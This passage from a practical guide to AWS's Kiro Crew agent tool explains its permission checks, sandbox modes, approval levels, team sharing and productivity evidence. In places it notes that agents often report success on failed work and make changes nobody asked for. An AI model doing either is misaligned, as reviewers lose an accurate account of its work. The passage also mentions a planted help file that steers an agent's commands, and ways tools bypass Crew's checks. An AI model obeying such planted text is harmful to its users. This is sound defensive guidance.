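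2. Crew compares the command with its list of denied commands. `make test` matches nothing on the list. `git push origin main` does, so Crew refuses it without asking anyone for approval. Other rules forbid deleting the home folder, dropping a database table or shutting down AWS servers. A harmful command that nobody thought to list goes on to the next check.
3. Crew applies the organisation's policy, if there is one. A policy can forbid whole kinds of action, but on a personal installation without one this check changes nothing.
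4. Crew stops its own file tools from opening protected files, such as SSH keys and the `.env` files where many projects keep passwords. The programs that `make test` starts open files themselves, so Crew leaves those to the sandbox.
5. Crew asks for approval if the settings require it. With October's default settings, `make test` runs without a question. A person can catch a harmful command that matches no rule, but only by reading it.
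6. Crew checks the form of the request, including its length, data types and characters. This stops malformed requests, though a well-formed one can still do harm.
7. The operating system runs the command in a sandbox, which hides certain folders from it and from every program it starts. NVIDIA recommends this kind of control because an application can inspect a command before it runs, but has no view of what the resulting program then does. Kiro describes the sandbox only as isolating files, so users shouldn't count on it to block internet connections. It also has to let the agent change the project's files, and so can't prevent a bad edit.
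8. Crew removes anything that looks like a password or key before the result appears in Slack. If the test log contains the address and password of a database, the developer sees a lock symbol instead. A password in an unusual format could still get through. This check cleans what people see, so the model provider may already have received the original text.

When Crew refuses the push to `main`, it tells the agent which actions are allowed instead, to keep the agent from retrying the same command. Crew also repeats the checks for denied commands and protected files just before an approved call runs, so a developer who clicks "approve" too quickly can't override those rules.

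None of the eight checks depends on what prompted the agent's command. If the planted help file leads to a command that looks ordinary, Crew treats that command like one the developer wanted. The surest way to limit the damage is to give the agent an account that can't reach anything valuable.

Crew has a few protections outside this sequence. If an agent tries to send a file that seems to contain a password, Crew refuses until a person approves that one delivery on the Gateway's machine. According to Kiro, a guard against guessed values has also been on by default since version 0.13.0. For example, an agent might ask for a ticket's number and, in the same batch of calls, try to close ticket 4411. Crew refuses the second call if the agent hasn't seen that number yet.

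### What each sandbox mode hides

The sandbox has three modes:

| Mode | Hidden from programs the agent starts | Still visible |
|---|---|---|
| `auto` | Encryption keys and logins for Google Cloud, Azure and Docker | Logins for AWS, SSH and Kubernetes |
| `strict` | All of the above, including AWS, SSH and Kubernetes | The list of SSH servers the machine has used |
| `off` | Nothing | Everything |

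Kiro recommends `auto` for most users because it lets agents fetch code over SSH and use AWS's command-line tools. But it also lets agents see the logins that an AWS customer would probably least like to lose. For the library upgrade, the agents need the code and the tests but not the company's AWS account, so `strict` is the better choice.

In `strict` mode, Git can't read the SSH keys it may need to fetch or push code. The developer can get around this by allowing SSH agent forwarding. An SSH agent is a small program, unrelated to AI, that holds the developer's keys and uses them on request, so the key files can stay hidden. Crew leaves forwarding off until the developer creates a consent file from their own terminal. After that, any program the AI agent runs can use every key the SSH agent holds, so the SSH agent should hold only one key, with access to the repositories the job needs.

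The sandbox can fail outside Docker too, and Crew then refuses to start the agent. This happens on Ubuntu 23.10 and later when the user opens the AppImage, a version of the desktop app packed into one file. Kiro's *Troubleshooting* gives two commands for this case. The first checks for the problem and the second fixes it:

```
kirocrew sandbox status
sudo kirocrew sandbox install-profile
```

Turning the sandbox off would also get the agent running, but would expose every login on the machine.

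In version 0.4.0, Kiro added an encrypted vault for passwords that agents' tools need. For example, the configuration file for the ticket system's MCP server can contain the reference `secret://TICKETS` instead of a password. Crew looks up the password when it starts the server, so an agent that reads the file sees only the reference.

### From Interactive to Autopilot

Crew has five approval levels, which differ in how much an agent can do without asking:

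| Level | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
| Interactive | Nothing that needs approval |
| Trust this command | The same tool with exactly the same arguments, for the rest of the session |
| Trust this tool | The same tool with any arguments, for the rest of the session |
| Automatic | Every call that passes the rules, the policy and the sandbox |
| Autopilot | Every call in one session that no rule forbids |

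A developer can trust a single command or a whole tool, and the two levels are easy to confuse. If the developer trusts the command `make test`, the agent can repeat the tests without asking. Trusting the tool that runs shell commands lets the agent run any command that the rules allow.

Automatic is the general default, and users can turn on Autopilot for a single session. Kiro advises using Autopilot sparingly because it "removes the human gate for tool calls", but Automatic already skips most human approvals. A user who never turns on Autopilot may wrongly assume that Crew will ask before running anything important.

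Asking the developer to approve every tool call slows the work. If the 15 upgrades needed 40 tool calls each and each approval took five seconds, the developer would spend 50 minutes approving them, and the work would stop whenever they left the desk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

Data from Claude Code users support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. The 3% doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests may have been harmless. But 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A Crew user will probably get more from reading the spec or the conductor's plan closely than from approving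 600 separate calls.

Crew has made the prompts somewhat easier to handle. The developer can approve or reject several waiting calls at once, or reject one and let the agent revise it. Crew summarizes long commands and shows the full text when the developer points at the summary. The full text is worth reading before approving anything that deletes or sends data.

By November 2026, Kiro's editor and web app also offered a middle option called "Approve for me". A model approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and leaves the rest for the user to decide. Kiro announced the option for those two products but did not announce it for Crew.

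### How the defaults changed

Kiro's documents from August and October describe the defaults differently:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Approval | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Release notes for 0.1.2 | No default given | "Opt-in" |
| 9 August | README | Interactive, in a sample configuration | `auto`, in the same sample |
| 12 October | Security page | Automatic by default | `auto` by default |
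| 20 October | Configuration page | `auto`, in a sample configuration | `auto` by default |

As of October, Crew runs permitted calls without asking and has the sandbox on by default. The August defaults are less certain, because a sample configuration doesn't necessarily show the defaults and Kiro's launch post says only that tool requests "can require approval". AWS most likely changed the approval default from Interactive to Automatic between 9 August and 12 October.

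The sandbox probably became standard even earlier. Kiro described it as opt-in at launch, but a sample from Kiro five days later had it turned on. But the sample may only have shown the setting AWS recommended.

AWS doesn't seem to have drawn attention to either change. Kiro's release notes for version 0.2.0 don't mention one, and neither do those for 0.3.0, those for 0.4.0 or those for 0.13.0. Anyone who installed Crew in August should look up the settings on their own machine:

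```
kirocrew config get agent.approval_mode
kirocrew config get agent.sandbox
```

An older installation may still have Interactive stored from August. The command `kirocrew config defaults --adopt` replaces old defaults with current ones, so it could switch that installation to Automatic. To prevent this, the user can first run `kirocrew config defaults --keep agent.approval_mode`, which records the old value as intentional.

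The Task Runner needs a separate check. According to Kiro's September documentation, a run stops by default whenever an agent needs permission, but this may no longer happen under Automatic. A short daytime run will show how the installed version behaves.

### Policies that an agent can't loosen

An organisation can set a policy, which is an upper limit on what agents may do, and add narrower profiles for particular tasks. Crew allows an action only if both the policy and the profile permit it. For example, a company's policy might let agents read files and run commands but forbid publishing. If the profile for a Bot that sorts issues permits only reading, the Bot can only read. Adding publishing to its profile would not let it publish, because the policy forbids it.

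Crew gives programs in the sandbox read-only access to the policy, the profiles and the list of denied commands. An agent can therefore accept tighter limits for a task, but can't edit the files to give itself more freedom.

Administrators can publish one policy at a web address, and every machine running Crew fetches it and checks for updates. According to Kiro, a machine that can't reach the address keeps using the last copy it fetched. If a new policy contains an error, such as a misspelled sandbox setting, Crew rejects it and keeps the current limits. Administrators can catch such errors beforehand with `kirocrew policy validate` and use `kirocrew policy explain` to see how Crew would handle a particular tool call.

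Crew's LTS edition for organisations has stricter approval controls. Administrators choose which approval levels users can pick, and automatic approval stays off until a rule allows it. They also decide which chat apps an agent can use and which internet addresses its fetch tool can reach. According to Kiro, if administrators write no rules, chat apps and network access stay blocked, but file access, shell commands and scheduled jobs keep Kiro's normal defaults.

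A team that already uses Kiro may have written its own rules in `permissions.yaml`, which the Kiro editor and newer versions of Kiro CLI share. Standard Crew didn't use that file in version 0.3.0, according to *Modern Security Basics from the Five Kiro Brothers* (Katoh, 2026), a talk given at a security meeting in August. The team therefore has to enter the same restrictions in Crew as well.

### The signed log

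Crew records tool calls, approvals, refusals and other security events, including messages it dropped from strangers. If the payments service behaves oddly in the morning, the developer can see which commands the agent ran during the night and which ones Crew refused. These commands show recent events, show the full record and check whether anyone has altered it:

```
kirocrew security events
kirocrew security audit
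kirocrew security verify
```

The last command works because Crew signs the entries with a secret key. If someone changes an entry without the key, the signature no longer matches. The mismatch reveals tampering but can't restore the original text, so a company that may need the log as evidence should keep a copy on another machine.

Crew leaves the key out of backups and creates a new one when a user restores a backup. Old entries may therefore fail the check on a new machine even if nobody has changed them. It is safer to run `kirocrew security verify` and save the result before switching machines.

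### What Crew's checks don't cover

A tool that a developer has approved in advance in Claude Code's settings can run without Crew's approval, and Crew neither checks the call against its denied commands nor logs it. Tools that the owner has approved in advance in an MCP configuration file can also skip Crew's approval. The owner can put these back under Crew's checks by setting `mcp.honour_auto_approve` to `false` and restarting the Gateway, except for tools that their server declares safe.

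Windows has no equivalent of the sandbox that Crew uses on Linux and macOS. In August, Crew would not run agents on Windows until the user agreed to run them without a sandbox. By October, it relied on a sandbox inside Kiro CLI and would not start if that sandbox was off. Version 0.4.0 added a limit on processes and memory, which can stop a runaway program from freezing the computer but doesn't hide any files from the agents.

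Crew's safety also depends on the harness it runs on. In August, AWS (2026) announced a fix for a security flaw in versions of Kiro CLI for Windows before 2.10.0. Anyone who installed Kiro CLI separately should check its version as well as Crew's.

No independent security review of Kiro Crew itself appears to have been published. AWS's ISO 27001 certificate covers Kiro, and more recently its SOC 2 Type II report does too. Both involve independent auditors, but they assess how AWS manages security as an organisation and don't test Crew's code. Katoh's talk explains how Crew is built but isn't an audit. Because Crew's source is public, a company with strict requirements could commission its own review, though Kiro CLI's source isn't public.

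### A starting configuration

These settings suit a developer about to give Crew its first long job on a Linux or macOS machine:

| Setting | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A separate login with access to the job's repositories and test data, but not to production | It limits the harm from a call that passes every check |
| Backup | A copy of any database the agents can change | None of the checks can restore deleted data |
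| Harness | Kiro's own | Claude Code can run some tools that Crew's rules and log miss |
| Sandbox | `strict` | `auto` leaves AWS, SSH and Kubernetes logins visible |
| Approval | Interactive | The first job shows which commands the work really needs |
| Denied commands | All the built-in rules, plus the company's own deployment command | These rules apply even in Autopilot |
| Tools approved in advance | `mcp.honour_auto_approve` set to `false` | More calls go through Crew's checks |
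| Passwords for MCP servers | In the vault | An agent that reads the configuration file won't find them |

The advice on accounts and backups follows Kiro's guidance for Kiro CLI users who want to approve every tool at once. Kiro also warns them never to do so in production.

The developer can choose Interactive under Settings → Security and make two of the other changes from a terminal:

```
kirocrew config set agent.sandbox strict
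kirocrew config set mcp.honour_auto_approve false
kirocrew restart
```

With Interactive on, an overnight job would stop at its first question. After supervising one or two jobs, the developer can turn on Autopilot for a single overnight session without changing the general setting, so the next session asks again. Scheduled jobs can't use a chat's Autopilot setting and may have to wait for an answer. For these, version 0.13.0 has a preview feature that notifies the developer in a chat app when a tool needs approval.

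## Sharing one crew among a team

Kiro Crew began as a tool for one person. Kiro introduced it in August 2026 as "a personal AI agent" that needed no rented server or new account. Version 0.14.0, which AWS announced on 30 November at its re:Invent conference, added Shared Kiro Crew, which needs a rented server and a new account.

A shared crew is one installation of Crew that several developers use on a remote machine. It has its own identity, so it can sign in to other services without using a developer's account. Members share its memory, skills, schedules, webhooks, connected tools and spending budget, according to GameBusiness.jp's *1人の指摘がチーム全員のAIエージェントに効く、記憶と手順書を共有する開発チーム向けの仕組み* (2026), a Japanese summary of AWS's launch post.

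### An overnight problem changes hands

Suppose refunds start failing at 2:00 a.m., and Ines, who is on call until 8:00, asks the shared crew to find out why. An agent first tests whether slow replies from the bank are the cause by repeating the failed requests on a test system with a longer timeout. They fail again. The agent then finds that the failures began after an http-client upgrade, but Ines's shift ends before it identifies the cause.

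When Karl takes over, he opens Crew on his own laptop, switches to the shared crew and finds the session, with Ines's messages and the agent's replies. He can see that a longer timeout didn't help, so he doesn't spend half an hour trying it again. Sharing worked this way for Iwasa (2026), in *[アップデート] Kiro Crew をチームで共有して利用できる「Shared Kiro Crew」を使ってみた*, a hands-on test from 6 December. Iwasa typed a message in one browser, and both the message and the agent's answer appeared in another user's app.

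Any member can step in when the crew gets something wrong, according to Faisal (2026) in *AWS Opens re:Invent 2026 With a Rebuilt Amplify, Shared Kiro Crews*. Karl can tell the agent to forget the bank and compare the two versions of the library, and a colleague who has just read the session can tell it to do something else. Crew records each request, correction and approval under the name of the person who made it. The team can therefore see who misdirected the agent, but the record doesn't prevent two people from giving conflicting instructions.

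The simplest rule is that only the person on call directs the session for an incident. A colleague with another theory could test it in a copy of the conversation, made with the `/fork` command that Kiro added in version 0.13.0. The team should first check that the command works in a shared crew.

The session also leaves out whatever Ines did elsewhere, such as phoning the bank or running a command in her own terminal. She can add that in a last message:

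```
Handover, 08:00
Ruled out: slow replies from the bank. They confirmed by phone.
Suspect: the http-client upgrade. Not proved yet.
Changed: nothing in production.
Do not restart the refund queue. Some customers would be paid twice.
```

Karl should still read the test output himself, because agents often report success on work that has failed. If the agent wrongly ruled out the timeout, the shared session will pass that mistake on to him too.

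### One correction for everybody

AWS's example of a shared correction also comes from a payment system. A reviewer tells the crew to retry a call only after a timeout, and to work out the remaining time before each attempt. If a call may take three seconds in all and the first attempt has used two, the next one gets one second. The crew corrects the code and writes the rule into a skill file. A week later, another team member asks for similar code, and the crew applies the rule without a reminder.

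A bad rule spreads just as easily. Suppose the reviewer was correcting code that only looks up balances, where repeating a request does no harm. If the skill's description just says "how to call the bank", the crew could use it for refunds the following week. The bank may have already paid a refund when the request times out, so a retry could pay the customer twice unless the bank can recognise the repeated request.

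A better version states its own limits:

```
---
name: bank-retries
description: When to retry calls to the bank, including refunds
---
Retry only after a timeout. Never retry a call that moves money
unless it carries a request ID that the bank checks.
Give each attempt only what is left of the original 3 seconds.
Ask Karl before changing this file.
```

GameBusiness.jp reports that each skill has its own file, which every team member can open and edit. The team can let the crew write and update skills by itself or require a person's approval first.

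Shared memory is harder to supervise. The team can inspect, back up and export it, but few people will read through a database every week, so a rule that affects money or customers' data belongs in a skill. If a skill turns out to be wrong, correcting the file doesn't fix the code the crew has already written with it, so somebody has to review the pull requests made since the skill was added.

### Which people and repositories belong together

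Lojo argues that IT teams now have to decide which people, repositories and tools belong in the same crew, as well as which coding agent to use. Each choice has a cost:

| Decision | Choice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People and repositories | One crew for the whole department | Every member may learn what is in every repository the crew can read |
| | One crew per service | Teams have to copy useful skills between crews, and each crew adds to the bill |
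| Skills | The crew writes them freely | A wrong rule can reach everyone before anybody has read it |
| | A person approves them first | The crew repeats its mistake until that person has time |
| Scheduled jobs | The crew pays | One careless job can use up everyone's credits |
| | The developer who wants the job runs it in a personal crew | The job depends on one person's credits and installation |
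| Sensitive work | In the shared crew | Every member can read it |
| | In a private session | Colleagues can't take it over, and the crew learns nothing from it |

Choosing which repositories a shared crew can access needs the most care, because the crew uses its own account on services such as GitHub and Jira. If that account can read the payroll code, a contractor who shares the crew could presumably ask for a summary of code they can't open on GitHub themselves. It is safer to give the crew access only to what its least trusted member may see, which means using separate crews for repositories with different readers.

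Accounts can also limit what the crew does. In AWS's example, a crew that reviews code can comment and request changes but can't approve or merge. A crew that upgrades libraries would need permission to push a branch and open a pull request, but it could still leave merging to people. AWS says nobody gets terminal or administrator access to the crew's machine. A company that hosts its own crew has to enforce this itself, since Iwasa set up the test machine from a terminal with that kind of access.

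### Who can read a session

Members can read one another's sessions, which Lojo presents as a tradeoff for easier handovers. This mostly helps during an incident. It is less welcome when a developer pastes in a customer's complaint, investigates a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed, or asks a question they'd rather the whole team didn't see. People may ask fewer of those questions, or ask them in a tool that the company doesn't control.

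Sharing a crew can also expose old conversations. When Iwasa added a user, that user could open a chat from before the machine was shared. A team is therefore better off starting with a new installation. Sharing one developer's long-running remote crew would save some of the work of teaching a new one, but it could also show colleagues months of that developer's chats.

Developers can keep sensitive work in a personal Crew, because its conversations and memory don't carry over to the shared one. Colleagues may be able to read a Temporary chat in the shared crew while it is open, so it isn't a substitute for a personal Crew.

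SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a competing product whose shared bots, unlike Crew, keep each person's conversations and memories private while everyone uses the same skills. Colleagues can still work with a bot together in a Slack channel. With such a bot, Ines could have asked her basic questions in private, but Karl would have needed her notes unless she had investigated in a shared Slack channel. A team that mainly wants common rules may prefer private conversations, but Crew's open sessions are more useful to a team that hands over incidents every day.

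### Who pays for scheduled jobs

Scheduled jobs that use Kiro count towards the crew's budget rather than a developer's personal quota, so a nightly check of the payments service no longer uses the credits of whoever set it up.

A scheduled job competes with everybody else's work for the shared budget. A check that calls a model every minute could use up the budget within days, and Ines might then find at 2 a.m. that the crew can't start an investigation. Each scheduled job should have a named person to review its cost once a week, and the on-call developer should keep a personal crew ready as a fallback.

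A shared crew can also run on Claude Code or Codex. Anthropic or OpenAI would presumably bill those jobs separately, so Kiro's budget wouldn't limit their cost.

### Availability and price

AWS had announced neither a price nor an availability date when Faisal wrote on 1 December. Iwasa had a crew running within days, but needed several things first:

- a Kiro account with credit pooling, which lets users draw on common credits (older subscriptions don't work)
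- a remote machine that runs Crew
- a paid Kiro seat for each member, who also needs an account in IAM Identity Center, AWS's company sign-in service

An administrator creates the crew in the Kiro console and sets its budget. The console then issues a key, which it shows only once. The administrator copies the key to the remote machine, restarts Crew, and can then add members. The crew appears automatically in each member's app.

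Iwasa noticed an extra seat on the account after creating the crew, and concluded that each shared crew costs $20 a month. If members' seats cost the same, five developers with one crew would pay for six seats, or $120 a month. Splitting the work among three crews would raise that to $160. These totals exclude the remote machine and any extra credits.

In the first version, the app showed a limit of 999,999 credits for the user Iwasa added, so the console is a better place to check the budget. Iwasa also found the word "crew" confusing, because it refers to the whole remote installation and not to a Bot. In October, when a remote crew had a single owner, Kiro's documentation required both machines to run the same version of Crew. If that still applies, the whole team has to upgrade together, and a member who updates early could lose access.

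### What the first reactions say

In AWS's example, a person noticed the mistake and explained the rule, and the crew wrote it down. Early coverage made the feature sound more automatic than that. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a workspace where coding bots learn from each other's mistakes.

Iwasa had wondered how colleagues could benefit from the abilities a personal crew gains as it collects memory. Iwasa sees Shared Kiro Crew as one answer, but it shares the whole working environment rather than the abilities of one agent or Bot, and the seats make it more expensive. The test covered setting up and reading sessions, not weeks of work by a real team.

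LeMagIT reports that analysts and companies expect this kind of collaboration to require an organisational project. In *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Millward, 2026), AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, said of agents in general that customers who had simply added them to existing processes got some results, but not dramatic ones. She was promoting AWS's partners, who sell help with redesigning those processes, so she had a reason to stress the difficulty.

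Her point still fits the on-call example. Ines and Karl need a rule about who directs the agent, a habit of writing handover notes and somebody to check new skills, and the software provides none of these. A team that already argues about who owns the payments service will probably keep arguing about it when they share a crew.

### A four-week pilot

A first trial could involve the four developers who take turns on call for the payments service. They all have access to its code already, so visible sessions reveal little that is new. The crew would do two jobs: investigate incidents and comment on pull requests. These limits would keep the trial small:

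| Part of the pilot | Limit |
|---|---|
| Machine | A new installation with no old chats |
| Code | The payments repository only |
| Permissions | Read code and test logs, comment on pull requests; no merging and no access to production |
| Skills | Two of the developers can approve them, so one absence doesn't hold up a correction |
| Budget | 2,000 credits for the month |
| Scheduled jobs | One, on weekday mornings |
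| Private work | Customers' data and unfixed security flaws stay out of the crew |

Whenever unfinished work is handed over, the incoming developer notes whether the session and the handover message were enough to continue from. The reviewers also count how often they have to repeat a correction the crew has already stored.

The team should stop the pilot at once if a member sees something they have no right to see, or if a wrong skill gets into merged code. It should also stop if the incoming developer had to call the previous one in more than three of the first six handovers. Six handovers are too few to prove much, but the crew would already have failed at the job the team is paying for. Before shutting the crew down, the developers can export its memory and copy any good skills into the repository, then remove the members and cancel the crew's key.

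## Judging whether the tool is worth using

AWS's main evidence for Kiro Crew is how quickly it spread inside Amazon. In its August 2026 launch post, Kiro reports that more than 39,000 Amazon "builders" adopted the tool in less than six months. Nearly 500 people contributed 597 updates, at an average of 143 commits a week. None of these figures measures how much work was finished, how good it was, or how much time the tool saved.

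### What the adoption figures count

AWS doesn't say what counts as a user. Kiro writes that Amazon staff "adopted" the tool, while in The Stack's *Amazon open sources its enterprise safe OpenClaw alike*, Matt Garman says only that people had used it. His wording would include someone who opened MeshClaw once in March. In May, Amazon said "thousands" of employees were automating tasks with it each day. The two figures come from different months, but the number of people who have ever used a tool can be many times the number who use it daily.

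The 500 contributors make up about 1.3% of the users. If each made at least one update, only about 100 of the 597 updates came from someone who had already made one. That fits the developers' account of colleagues who fixed one small problem of their own, but it also means few of the 500 were regular maintainers.

The updates and commits must be different, since 143 commits a week would reach 597 in just over four weeks. AWS doesn't explain what an update is. Kiro's product page gives the total as 567 instead of 597, with every other figure the same. One number may be a typo, or AWS may have counted on two different days. The gap is only 5%, but it gives buyers a reason not to treat these figures as audited statistics.

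### Needless tasks and token leaderboards

On 12 May 2026, almost three months before the release, the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that, according to some employees, colleagues were giving MeshClaw unnecessary work to raise their token totals. Amazon had begun earlier that year to track how many tokens employees used and to show the results on internal leaderboards. It also had a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week.

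Amazon told staff it wouldn't use the token statistics in performance evaluations. Several employees believed managers were watching the statistics anyway, and one said the tracking "creates perverse incentives". By the time of the article, Amazon had stopped showing the statistics to whole teams, so only employees and their managers could see them.

Amazon replied that MeshClaw helped thousands of employees automate repetitive work every day, and called it an example of "empowering teams" to try AI tools. It also said it was committed to developing AI safely. In the statement as the Financial Times quoted it, Amazon didn't address the needless tasks.

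At the end of May, Amazon closed one of the leaderboards, KiroRank. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026), a spokesperson called KiroRank an informal tracker built by a group of employees. Amazon still tracks token use to measure costs.

The ranking had come with rewards, though. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees found ways to game the system* (2026) mentions internal badges for AI use. Amazon's official reason for retiring the leaderboard was that it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Employees interviewed for 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* suspected that the real reasons were cheating and waste. Some admitted to cheating, one of them after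 managers had complained about the employee's low AI use.

Other large companies had the same problem. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely in *The Pulse* about asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it build prototypes of features nobody planned to ship. Engineers at Meta said many colleagues ran an internal agent, similar to OpenClaw, that used enormous numbers of tokens for little or no result. A tool that works unattended makes it easy to inflate usage this way, because nobody has to type the pointless requests.

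### What this means for the 39,000

Needless tasks inflate the number of tokens much more than the number of users. An employee who ran MeshClaw all night to climb a leaderboard still counted as one user. The Financial Times doesn't estimate how many people did this. Even if half of the 39,000 users had only been trying to look busy, about 19,500 would remain.

The weekly target casts more doubt on the user count, because it gave people a reason to open some AI tool whether or not they had a use for it. Amazon also began to roll MeshClaw out widely in the weeks before the May article. InfoQ quotes Muhammad Ishaq, chief technology officer of the software company Nextbridge, who was impressed that the tool had gained so many users "without a mandate". Nobody has reported that Amazon specifically required staff to use MeshClaw, but an 80% target for AI use makes it hard to believe that the growth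 was purely voluntary.

Pressure to try a tool can make sense. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, criticised Amazon's incentives but also argued that most people need an incentive to change how they work. Some employees who opened MeshClaw to meet a target may have found it useful and kept using it.

The contributions are better evidence than the headcount because writing an improvement that colleagues keep takes more effort than starting a pointless job, although an agent may have written some of those improvements too. The number of people who used MeshClaw each week before and after the KiroRank leaderboard closed would be better evidence still. If that number held steady, the leaderboard probably wasn't why people used the tool. AWS has published only the running total of users, which can't show whether weekly use fell.

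### Evidence since the release

Kiro's public code repository is busy. A copy from 9 August held 1,794 commits, about twelve and a half weeks' work at the advertised pace. AWS may have published only part of the earlier history, or the advertised pace may be an average of only the busiest months.

Between 4 August and 30 November, AWS took Kiro Crew from version 0.1.2 to 0.14.0. If it released every version in between, a new one came out about every nine days. AWS may fix problems quickly at that pace, but guides and reviews also go out of date quickly.

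Kiro's Bot demonstration had 1,468 open issues, including 316 from the previous seven days, or about 45 a day. Of the total, 695 were feature requests, 367 were bugs, and the remaining 406 were apparently neither.

A long list of open issues can reflect popularity as much as poor quality, and agents can file issues faster than people do. The demonstration doesn't show how many issues the maintainers had closed. Someone deciding whether to adopt Crew can check in the repository how long the maintainers took to answer the last 20 bug reports, especially those about lost work or permissions.

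According to InfoQ, developers reacted mostly positively. Many were trying Crew for scheduled tasks, build system migrations, and sorting the updates that GitHub's Dependabot proposes for outdated libraries. Some complained that Crew used tokens much faster than Kiro CLI. That is plausible, because Crew adds stored memory to its sessions and may start several agents for one request, but InfoQ gives no measurements. Some of the praise was for benefits that people expected. For example, Mathi M, an architect at Verizon, thought that keeping context across sessions "will save tons of redundant prompt engineering".

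AWS quotes two satisfied users on the product page. One, Akim Akimov, writes that his group spends less time "chasing tickets" and more on engineering decisions. Neither user gives figures or describes a particular job, and AWS chose which users to quote.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how well Kiro Crew completes work. Iwasa's trial of the shared version didn't measure this. The benchmarks of long jobs and agent teams used other harnesses, so they can't show whether Crew's memory, retries and reviews improve its results.

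### Crew or one of its rivals

Crew can also run on Claude Code or Codex, so a team that already uses one of these has to decide whether it needs what Crew adds, mainly memory, schedules, long task runs and access from chat apps. If a developer is at the keyboard for most of the job, using Claude Code or Codex alone is simpler and leaves one less program to maintain.

The other main difference is where the agents work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) and GitHub's *GitHub Copilot: Meet the new coding agent* (2025) describe agents that take a task, work on it in a temporary cloud environment and offer the changes for review. Kiro Web works similarly. A developer can start it by adding the label `kiro` to a GitHub issue, and according to Kiro, nobody else can assign it tasks on that developer's behalf. In a shared crew, however, any member can direct the agents.

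| What the team needs | Tool to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that depend on software on one particular machine | Kiro Crew | The agents can work on that machine |
| Protection for the developer's own computer | Kiro Web | It destroys the cloud sandbox after each session |
| Help during work that a developer supervises | Claude Code or Codex alone | The team doesn't have to run a Gateway |
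| Recurring work with a memory the team can inspect | Kiro Crew | Schedules and memory are part of the product |
| Common skills but private conversations | SpaceXSI's Team Bots | Members of a shared crew can read one another's sessions |

These are reasons to try one tool before another, but they don't show which one writes better code. A fair comparison would need the same model and the same tasks in each tool.

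### Why writing code faster may not save time

Developers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

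The AI tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the 19% figure can't be used to predict Crew's effect. The mistaken belief is still a good reason to time the work instead of surveying users.

METR ran another trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true saving may have been larger. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

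Reviewing the agents' code can use up some of the time they save. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time was 91% higher. The analysis can't prove that AI caused either change, since busy teams may also adopt new tools sooner.

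Agents also tend to change more than they need to. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes agents that, when asked for one repair, also rewrite helper functions, add checks and write dozens of tests for cases that already worked. Agents were nearly twice as likely as people to add defensive checks. A reviewer then has to find the repair among changes nobody asked for and make sure none of them broke anything.

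### A trial with 20 tasks

A trial needs a measure that people can't raise just by running more agents. Amazon learned this with token counts. In an article about the team led by Kathy Kam, Kiro's head of engineering, Doerrfeld warns that people also game counts of code lines and pull requests. He recommends tracking rollbacks and repeated prompts instead, and judging success by what customers get.

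A team of three or four developers could run a trial like this:

1. List 20 small tasks that the team would do anyway, such as library upgrades and bug repairs. Write the acceptance tests before anyone knows who or what will do the work.
2. Sort the tasks into ten pairs of similar size. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which task goes to Crew. The team does the other in its usual way, including any AI tools it already uses.
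3. Keep the same version of Crew, the same model and the same settings throughout.
4. Have everyone write down the minutes they spend on each task, including reviewing. The time an agent works alone doesn't count unless somebody is waiting for it.
5. Wait 30 days after the last merge, then count the changes that the team had to undo or repair.

The ten tasks done in the usual way are the baseline. Old records are a poor substitute because few teams know how long their past reviews took. Assigning tasks by coin flip prevents developers from giving Crew only the tasks they expect it to do well, and a task assigned to the usual method has to stay there.

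| What to record | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | Merged changes that pass the acceptance tests | Ten tiny changes look better than five useful ones |
| Review time | Minutes spent by every reviewer | Careless reviews look efficient |
| Rollbacks | Changes undone or repaired within 30 days | Some faults appear later |
| Repeated prompts | Times a person had to correct or restate a request | The count stays low if the person gives up early |
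| Cost | Credits used, plus everyone's hours | A cheap failure still has to be done again |

The team should agree on a target beforehand, for example 15% fewer human hours per accepted change, with no more rollbacks than usual. Otherwise they may be tempted to judge the tool by whichever row looks best.

Ten pairs can reveal only a large difference. If Crew made no difference, it would win at least eight of them in about one trial in 18. Six or seven wins would be a reason to extend the trial but not to buy licences for the whole department.

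Crew's standard limits don't cap credits, so one person in the trial should also check the balance every morning. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company cuts off an employee's access when their AI spending suddenly jumps, and restores it if the increase was deliberate. These cutoffs have stopped runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems.

### A trial in which review uses up the gain

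In this example, all the numbers are invented. The payments team finishes the trial and adds up the hours that people spent on each set of ten tasks:

| People's time | Usual way | With Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the tasks | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Writing code, or prompting and correcting the agents | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| Reviewing | 5 hours | 17 hours |
| Repairs after review | 3 hours | 5 hours |
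| Rollbacks and their repair | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| **Total** | **37 hours** | **37 hours** |

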